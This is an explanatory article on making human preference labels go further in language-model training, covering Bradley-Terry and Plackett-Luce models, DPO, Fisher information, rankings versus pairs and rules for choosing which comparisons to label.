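# Getting more from each human preference label when training language models

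## What a preference label is and what it costs

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train language models to write answers that people like. They need these labels, or something similar, because a language model has only learned to continue text after its first stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at that early stage. When given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

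For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers can use that check to train a model. No program can check whether a summary kept the parts that mattered, or whether a reply to an anxious person had the right tone. People can judge these things, and they find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The people who pick are called annotators, and their time makes this method expensive.

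### From one prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows a single case from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

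The label consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. It doesn't record why the annotator preferred $y_w$, which could have been because of the name, the fuller sentence or the caveat. It usually doesn't record the strength of the preference either. Some annotation screens offer an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The preferred response isn't necessarily correct. Lambert points out that a label may still be useful when both responses are wrong, as long as one is less wrong.

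In the PRISM case the two answers came from different models. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer samples both from the model in training, after a round of practice on example answers. The labels then go into fitting a reward model. This is normally a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of a response to a prompt. Nobody ever tells the reward model what the score of a response should be. It has to infer scores from wins and losses, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

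$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements would favour the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

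To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average over all labels of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With a gap of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the favoured answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Each label pushes the gap towards the annotator's choice. The size of the push equals the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label moves the model more when the model had given it a low probability.

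Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In symbols, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model can drift into responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. No annotator takes part in this stage. The reward model, trained on a limited number of human judgements, scores every response the language model now writes, so any mistake in it is applied just as widely.

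### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

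$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

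$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The language model also serves as its own reward model. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 4 since the start of training while that of the rejected one has fallen by 6, the implied score gap is $0.1\times(4+6)=1$, the same as in the 73% case.

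DPO saves computation and engineering effort, but it does not in itself save labels, since it trains on the same triples of prompt, winner and loser. It may even be at a theoretical disadvantage when labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues, reviewing recent results, conclude that an explicit reward model can be the better choice in that case.

### How much one comparison reveals

Some comparisons are more informative than others, and statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Roughly, it describes how quickly the observed data become improbable as a guess moves away from the true value. If even a slightly wrong guess fits the data badly, the information is high and the value can be estimated precisely. With enough data, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information.

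For a single comparison, the unknown value is the score gap between the two responses. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss twice with respect to that gap gives $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. The table applies this to a case where annotators judge the same pair repeatedly and the developer wants to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Score gap | Chance the better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
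|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 130 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | about 280 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | about 2,500 |

A label on an evenly matched pair of responses carries nearly three times the information of a label on a pair where one response is preferred 90% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, since we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

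Annotation projects rarely collect a hundred labels for one pair. They rely on the reward model to generalize from one pair to another, so the value of a label also depends on how the two responses differ. If the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the information in a comparison is $p(1-p)$ multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. When two responses are nearly identical, $p$ is close to 1/2, but a label on them provides almost no information because their features barely differ. The useful pairs are close in score and far apart in features. Because $p$ depends on the scores that the labels are supposed to reveal, the developer has to estimate it with the current reward model.

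### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be uncertain in two ways, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a weather forecaster in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Her uncertainty about whether it will rain is then aleatoric. It comes from the weather, and more records of the same kind won't tell her whether it will rain. Or she may put the chance at 20% based on little data. Her doubt about that figure is epistemic, meaning that it comes from her own ignorance and more records would reduce it.

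Preference labels involve both. If two summaries are equally good, annotators will keep splitting over them however many are asked. The reward model's prediction may also be near 50% because it was trained on little data about the prompt's subject, but in that case a few labels could change the prediction a lot. The Fisher information of the next label is about 0.25 in both cases, but the cases differ in how much uncertainty more labels can remove. Information is approximately additive, so if the score gap has a variance of 1, one even comparison raises the information from 1 to 1.25 and cuts the variance by 20%. If the variance is already down to 0.04, the same label raises the information from 25 to 25.25 and cuts the variance by 1%.

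An algorithm that requests labels wherever the reward model is least sure may therefore spend its budget on comparisons where people are evenly split. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected this problem when such selection did no better than random choice in their experiment. Researchers mostly use ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty (*RewardUQ*, 2026). They train several reward models, or several output layers on one model, from different starting points. If the members disagree, the labels so far are not enough to determine which response is better. If they all predict 50%, the responses are probably tied, although members that are too similar can also agree on a mistake.

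Noise depends on the annotator as well as on the pair. One common extension of Bradley-Terry, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each person. A label's information about the gap then scales with the square of that factor, so when two answers are evenly matched, someone with half the reliability supplies a quarter of the information. This extension treats disagreement as error, but often it isn't, because two careful people can want different things from an answer. Someone then has to decide whose preferences the language model should follow, and collecting more labels won't settle that.

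The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, also needs a qualification. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance remains however much data comes from the same source, and that only data from another source can remove it. Something similar can easily happen with preferences. If the longer response in every labelled pair is also the more accurate one, a million more such pairs will not show whether annotators were choosing length or accuracy. A pair with a short, accurate response and a long, inaccurate one would help show which.

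### What labels cost

A 2020 summarisation project used just under 100,000 comparisons to train a model whose summaries beat the human-written reference summaries. Gleave and Irving convert that scale into one person's working time. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work at 40 hours a week with no holidays. The five minutes are an assumption, and studies that timed annotators give better figures for particular tasks. Smaller jobs need far fewer comparisons, and an earlier project used only 5,000 to teach a model to continue text in a given style. Hurrying annotators can make labels cheaper, but it can also make them much worse. The same earlier project collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and got a model that copied out the opening sentences of the article. Its researchers blamed annotators under time pressure, who had preferred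 copied text because it was a quick guarantee of accuracy.

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. One-dollar labels probably take less than five minutes each, since at that pace they would bring in only 12 dollars an hour before the data company takes its share. He describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars as small. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer should expect to discard much of the early batches. Labels seem to work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer with a new model often has reason to buy new labels.

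There are four main ways to need fewer of them:

- An annotator can rank several responses to a prompt at once, which yields many pairwise preferences from one reading.
- An algorithm can choose which comparisons to send for labelling, in place of drawing them at random; this is active selection.
- A developer can reuse a reward model from one task on another, and collect only the labels that the new task still requires.
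- A routing system can give easy cases to an AI model and keep people, or experts, for the hard ones.

### Three meanings of "saving"

Researchers measure savings in at least three ways. The most common is to count labels. They run the same training twice, once with the new method and once with comparisons drawn at random, and compare how many labels each run needs to reach the same result. If the random baseline needs 10,000 labels and the new method needs 5,000, the data efficiency gain is 2.

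A developer who pays by the hour saves less. Suppose the 5,000 selected comparisons are close calls that take eight minutes each, while random ones take five. Labeling time falls from 833 hours for 10,000 random comparisons to 667 hours, so halving the number of labels saves only a fifth of the hours. Rankings raise the same difficulty, since one ranking of several responses may count as many pairwise labels but takes longer than one comparison.

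The remaining measure is how much the model improves on a fixed budget. The improvements tend to look modest because extra labels bring diminishing returns. If every doubling of the labels adds one percentage point to the reward model's accuracy, a data efficiency gain of 2 adds one point, so the same experiment can be described as needing half the labels or as gaining one point of accuracy. A fixed budget also has to cover the annotators' wages and the computing needed to generate and score candidate comparisons. Replacing 1,000 ordinary labels at one dollar each with 200 expert labels at ten dollars each cuts the number of labels by 80% but doubles the bill.

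## What a ranking of several responses adds to a single comparison

An annotator who ranks $K$ responses to a prompt orders $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. These comparisons provide less information than the same number of separate labels, because pairs within one ranking overlap in what they reveal. Calculating how much less requires a model of how people rank.

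### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of winning the pick is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the responses from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

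$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses this is just the Bradley-Terry formula.

Take three responses, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. With A gone, B beats C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. Multiplying the two gives 0.486 for the ranking A, B, C. The other five work the same way:

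| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

A ranks above B in three of these rows, and their probabilities add up to 0.731, the same probability that Bradley-Terry gives for a score gap of 1. The same holds for every pair in every ranking, so a reward model can learn from pairs and rankings together on one scale of scores. This relies on the strong assumption that the odds between A and B stay the same whichever other responses are shown.

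### Why six pairs are not six labels

If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C, and that third pair needs no extra judgement. Three separate comparisons could form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible in a ranking. At the scores above, independent comparisons would produce a cycle in one direction or the other about 13% of the time.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, give an equivalent description of the model that makes the overlap easier to see. The annotator forms an impression of each response, equal to its score plus random noise, and sorts the responses by impression. Each response gets only one draw of noise per ranking, so if that draw makes A look better, A gains against both B and C. Separate comparisons would each draw new noise, and errors average out only across new draws.

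Fisher information puts a number on this. Suppose $m$ responses remain and all have the same score, so that each has a chance of $1/m$ of winning the next pick. That pick carries information $\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$ about each response's score, which adds up to $1-\frac{1}{m}$ over all $m$ of them. The annotator picks from $K$ responses, then from $K-1$, and so on down to 2. The total is

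$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

For one pair the formula gives $2-1.5=0.5$, or 0.25 for each of the two scores. (An even comparison had information 0.25 in the previous section because the unknown there was the gap between the scores.) For four responses it gives $4-2.08=1.92$, so the ranking gives as much information as about $1.92/0.5 \approx 3.8$ independent comparisons spread evenly over the same six pairs. The same quantity, divided by $K$, appears in a bound that Hajek and colleagues proved on how precise any unbiased estimate of the scores can be.

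| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth in independent comparisons | Information per response read, relative to a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 2.7 |

The last column matters most if annotators spend most of their time reading. An annotator reads four texts to rank four responses and two to compare a pair, so the ranking yields about 1.9 times as much information per text. This ratio can't exceed 4, however long the ranking. Observing the annotator's impression of a response directly would give one unit of information about its score, and a response in an evenly matched pair already gives a quarter of that.

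Hajek and colleagues checked the mathematics in a simulation with 1,024 items, varying the length of the lists while keeping the number of items ranked fixed. Pairs gave about four times the squared error of the longest possible lists when the scores were equal, and about six times when the scores ranged from −2 to 2. The rankings came from the Plackett-Luce model itself, so the simulation doesn't test whether people rank this way.

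Unequal scores also slightly increase a ranking's advantage over a single comparison in the three-response example. At scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking has total information 0.84 and the average pair has 0.33, so the ranking is worth 2.5 comparisons, up from 2.3 with equal scores. As the gaps widen further, this figure approaches 3, the number of pairs, but both formats then yield little information.

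The table may overstate the benefit of ranking. An annotator who always likes longer answers will apply that taste throughout a ranking, which makes its pairs more correlated than the model assumes. Four responses can also form either one ranking on one prompt or two pairs on two different prompts. Covering more prompts may help because a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen. Ranking also takes time, and only timing studies of human annotators can show how much.

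### Fitting the ranking whole or splitting it into pairs

A developer can train the reward model on the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking, or split each ranking into all its pairs and use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, as if every pair were an independent label. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from an AI model's rankings, notes that splitting keeps every pair but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

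Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed both methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. In a language model, the second assumption amounts to training only the last layer. They also assumed limits on the size of the features and weights, and treated $K$ as a small constant because people struggle to compare many things at once. They cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

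Under these assumptions both methods converge on the true weights. Leaving out a small regularisation term, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the errors after $n$ rankings are at most

$$\text{whole: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}}\qquad\qquad \text{split: } C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$, which differs between the two results, shrinks as the allowed range of scores widens. In both formulas, $n$ is the number of rankings, so splitting each ranking into 36 pairs doesn't make the guarantee 36 times stronger.

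Zhu and colleagues think the factor $K^4$ comes from a loose proof, so it may not mean that splitting is better or that longer rankings make whole-ranking estimates worse. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, criticise several earlier analyses, including this one, for guarantees that don't improve, and sometimes get worse, with more feedback per query. Another theorem by Zhu and colleagues shows that, as $n$ grows, the errors of both methods approach normal distributions centred on zero, with a smaller variance for the whole-ranking fit. In their simulation, with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the whole-ranking fit also had the smaller error as $n$ grew, and its lead was wider for nine responses than for four.

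Splitting a ranking into pairs loses some information, but hardly enough to justify redesigning a training system. When all responses have equal scores, the pairwise loss uses only the number of other responses each one beat, and that number has variance $(K^2-1)/12$ for $K$ responses. Putting this into the variance formula of Zhu and colleagues makes a split ranking as informative as $\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ independent comparisons. For four responses that is 3.6, against 3.8 for the whole ranking, a loss of about 6%. For nine it is 10.8 against 12.3, a loss of about 12%.

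More worryingly, the same paper shows that choosing responses by their fitted scores can fail even with many labels. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which nearly all the labels compare the same two poor ones, and a single label compares one of these with a much better response. That single label is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and when it is, the fitted scores favour a poor response. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however many labels the developer adds to the first pair. A pessimistic version of the method, which lowers the score of responses unlike those in the data, avoids this. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical form of this pessimism. The same danger applies to rankings, since a longer ranking of similar responses still gives little information about different ones.

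### How OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT

OpenAI used rankings split into pairs to train InstructGPT, its model for following users' instructions. To collect comparisons faster, it asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, that makes about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, which by the equal-score calculation above were worth roughly 130,000 to 410,000 independent comparisons.

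Typical pairs were not evenly matched, though. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were alike and everyone followed the same scores, this rate would mean that the better response won about 84% of judgements, and each comparison would carry a little over half the information of one between evenly matched responses. Uneven matching lowers the value of separate comparisons as well as rankings.

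At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one training dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. With nine responses per prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same text for eight separate updates. This kind of model tended to overfit after one pass even without such repetition.

The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step. The model scores each response once, each pair's loss depends on the difference between two of those scores, and a single update uses the average loss over all the pairs:

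$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This stopped the overfitting and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also reduced computation, because nine responses need only nine passes through the model instead of one for each of the 36 pairs.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, so a ranking of nine counts the same as a ranking of four, although it holds about three times the information according to the table. Hajek and colleagues divide by $K-1$ in their pairwise method, which makes a ranking's weight proportional to its length. Annotators do the same work either way, so a developer with rankings of mixed lengths could easily test both.

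### Training the language model directly on rankings

DPO can also use rankings if a developer puts its implied score into the Plackett-Luce formula instead of the Bradley-Terry one. $Z(x)$ still cancels because every response in the ranking answers the same prompt. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) generalizes this idea in a framework called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which accepts many models of how people choose.

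Tang and Feng tested two ranking models, Plackett-Luce, which they call multinomial logit, and Mallows-RMJ. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. For a pair, the probability that the better response wins depends on the prompt but not on how much better the response is. Tang and Feng suggest that this makes training less sensitive to noisy feedback.

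In their experiment, an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked the responses instead of people. They took about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had the model in training write five responses to each. Ordinary DPO trained on the best and worst of the five. Other runs used the best response against the remaining four, or the top two in order. AI models then compared the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

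| Method | Feedback used | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO, split into pairs | top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | not reported |
| Plackett-Luce | best only | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
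| Plackett-Luce | top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ | best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ | best only | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ | top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

Mallows-RMJ with top-two feedback scores 53.0 on AlpacaEval 2, 12.8 points above DPO's 40.2. But Mallows-RMJ scores 48.7 with the same pairs as DPO, so about two thirds of the gain comes from switching from DPO to Mallows-RMJ, and only 4.3 points come from the richer feedback. Adjusting for answer length shrinks the total gain to 0.7 points. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-5-mini as judge, the gain disappears and the pairwise version of Mallows-RMJ does best.

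Results were also mixed for the other starting models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, top-two training with Mallows-RMJ had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6, compared with 19.9 for DPO, and a length-adjusted rate of 29.6, compared with 23.3, but the two methods tied on Arena-Hard. On Gemma-2-9B-it, top-two training scored 3.7 points higher than DPO before the length adjustment and 2.4 points lower afterward.

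Tang and Feng also report that top-two training with about 40% of the data performed comparably to DPO with all of it, as measured by an AI judge on AlpacaEval 2. That is a data efficiency gain of about 2.5, counted in prompts. It does not mean 60% less human work, because both methods started from a ranking of five responses and the change of model accounts for some of the gain.

The two rows that use the top two under Bradley-Terry and its extension give the most direct evidence on splitting. Training on the ranking as a unit beat training on the pairs it implies by 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, by 7 after the length adjustment and by 6 on Arena-Hard. It also took 3.5 hours instead of 11.5. Splitting loses far too little statistical efficiency to explain the differences in score. Repeated updates on the same responses, the problem OpenAI ran into, are a more likely cause. If so, the main lesson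 is to keep a ranking together during training, whichever formula the developer uses.

A language model may still rank responses incorrectly after training that fits rankings better. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether several models trained on preferences gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so for less than 60% of the pairs in common preference datasets. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly, even in its own training data.

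### When a partial ranking is enough

Annotators could choose only the best response, or rank only the top two or three. Under Plackett-Luce with equal scores, choosing the best of $K$ responses carries information $1-1/K$. That makes the choice worth 1.5 independent comparisons for four responses and 1.8 for nine, and always less than 2. The annotator still has to read every response.

Two theoretical papers reach a matching conclusion for an algorithm that decides which items to show. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) covers finding an item close to the best of $n$, and *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) covers putting all $n$ in nearly the right order. In both, if people name only a winner, showing them larger sets doesn't improve the rate of learning over showing them pairs. If they rank their top $m$, the number of queries can fall by roughly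 a factor of $m$. Most of the statistical benefit of a larger set therefore comes from the ordering.

Discarding the rest of the order loses much less information when that order was predictable. If the two weakest responses have scores of 0 and −3, the stronger one wins 95% of the time, and the last step of the ranking adds only 0.09 units of information instead of 0.5. The loss can also be small when annotators can't reliably tell the weaker responses apart, since the order of those responses would then be mostly noise.

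Tang and Feng's experiment fits this picture, at least with an AI labeller and plenty of data. They varied how much of the five-way ranking Mallows-RMJ used:

| Part of the ranking used | Worth in independent comparisons, at equal scores | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1.6 | 51.2 |
| Top two | 3.1 | 53.0 |
| Top three | 4.4 | 52.6 |
| All five in order | 5.4 | 51.1 |

The information more than triples from the first row to the last, but the win rate barely changes. The differences between rows are about as large as the standard error of 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places in a ranking are harder to judge and add noise. The 64,000 prompts may also have already supplied most of what the model could learn from this labeller, in which case a project with 1,000 prompts might benefit more from full rankings. The number of responses also mattered little.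 Choosing the best of three gave a win rate of 50.5%, close to the 51.2% for the best of five.

If a developer splits partial rankings into pairs, treating all the implied pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes, according to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016). Whether this happens depends on which part of the order people give. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, if annotators name only the best response, A wins 73% of the cases where either A or B wins, which is the correct figure. If they name only the worst, B comes last in 82% of the cases where either A or B does, and the split pairs would put the gap between their scores at about 1.5 instead of 1. A developer who collects "worst" labels can avoid this error by fitting the Plackett-Luce probability that a response comes last, which for three responses is the sum of two rows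 of the first table.

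## Rules for choosing the next comparison, and what theory proves about them

Ranking gets more out of the responses an annotator reads. Active selection concerns which responses the annotator reads in the first place. Most versions follow the same loop:

1. The language model writes several responses to each prompt in a pool. Any two responses to the same prompt form a candidate comparison.
2. A selection rule gives every candidate a number, based on the current reward model.
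3. Annotators label the candidates with the highest numbers.
4. The developer refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. The loop repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

Steps 1 and 2 take only computation, so a developer can generate many more candidates than annotators will see. The theory usually assumes that the developer refits the model after every label. Annotators answer too slowly for that, so in practice developers send them a batch of pairs each round. Batches can waste labels because a selection rule gives nearly identical pairs nearly the same score, so two such pairs can end up in the same batch even though a label on one would have made the other less useful.

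### Ties, disagreement and information

The simplest rule picks the pair closest to a tie, the one with the smallest $|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|$. This rule can't distinguish pairs the reward model hasn't learned to rank from pairs on which people disagree.

An ensemble helps to separate them. Suppose $M$ reward models predict chances $p_1,\dots,p_M$ that the first response wins, with average $\bar p$. The ensemble-variance rule picks the pair with the largest

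$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from information theory, which measures uncertainty as entropy. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has entropy $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at certainty. They wanted the comparison whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the model's parameters. Computing this directly means refitting the model for every candidate and every possible answer. They avoided that with a symmetry: the information the label gives about the parameters equals the information the parameters give about the label. This shared quantity is the mutual information, and with an ensemble it requires only the predictions:

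$$h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m)$$

Here $h(\bar p)$ is the total uncertainty about the label, and the average of the $h(p_m)$ is the part that would remain if the developer knew which member was right. Subtracting this average from the total leaves the epistemic part.

In the following example, every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for pair A. For pair B, half of them predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1.

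| Pair | Average prediction | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | $1-1=0$ bits |
| B | 0.5 | 0.16 | $1-0.47=0.53$ bits |

A rule that picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to a tie rates the two pairs equally. But if an annotator prefers the first response in pair B, the members that predicted 0.9 should get nine times the weight of those that predicted 0.1, which raises the weighted prediction from 0.5 to 0.82. The same label on pair A wouldn't change the members' relative weights.

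Finding the best set of comparisons in advance is computationally intractable in general. Houlsby and colleagues therefore choose the single best comparison at each step, an approach that earlier work had shown can come close to the optimum.

### Shrinking the confidence region

Statisticians who plan experiments have worked on a similar problem since at least 1960. Their methods suit a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features and $\theta$ the unknown weights, so that the score gap is $z^\top\theta$. After labels on pairs $z_1,\dots,z_t$, the information about the weights is

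$$F=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}p_s(1-p_s)\,z_sz_s^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $F$ invertible. The weights that fit the labels reasonably well form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the labels give little information. For a new pair, the variance of the estimated gap is about $v=z^\top F^{-1}z$.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Active Preference Optimization (APO), an algorithm that chooses the prompt and both responses together and labels the pair with the largest $v$. D-optimal design, a classical alternative, labels the pair that most reduces the ellipsoid's volume, which means maximising the determinant of $F$. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by $1+p(1-p)v$, so D-optimal design picks the pair with the largest $p(1-p)v$.

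When the remaining uncertainty is small, a first-order approximation puts all of these rules in the same terms:

| Rule | Ranks pairs by roughly | Weight on a 50% pair relative to a 90% pair with the same $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| APO | $v$ | 1 |
| D-optimal design | $p(1-p)\,v$ | 2.8 |
| Mutual information | $p(1-p)\,v$ | 2.8 |
| Ensemble variance | $[p(1-p)]^2\,v$ | 7.7 |
| Closeness to a tie | $p(1-p)$ | 2.8, ignoring $v$ |

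Mutual information and D-optimal design therefore choose nearly the same pairs under these conditions. Ensemble variance favors near-tied pairs more than either does, because a given disagreement about scores changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 50%.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling looks for the best response, and spends few labels on responses that are probably bad. It draws one plausible set of weights at random and acts as if they were true:

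$$\tilde\theta\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta,F^{-1}),\qquad y_1=\arg\max_y\ \tilde\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted set of weights and $\phi(x,y)$ the response's features. Suppose one response has an estimated score of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has 0.5 with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent, the weaker-looking response wins the draw about 31% of the time. A third response at −3, with the same standard error of 1, almost never wins. A rule that only sought uncertainty would find the responses at 0.5 and −3 equally interesting.

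A selection rule must also choose a second response to compare with $y_1$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combines two ways of doing this. The sparring mode draws a response at random, favouring those with high predicted scores, and the maximum-variance mode picks the response whose chance of losing to $y_1$ is most uncertain. In a test on a two-dimensional mathematical function, an equal mix of the two found the optimum with the fewest comparisons. For language models, the method estimates uncertainty only in the last layer, about 512 parameters on top of a frozen network, because the matrix for all the parameters would be too large to store.

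### Ensemble selection in robotics and games

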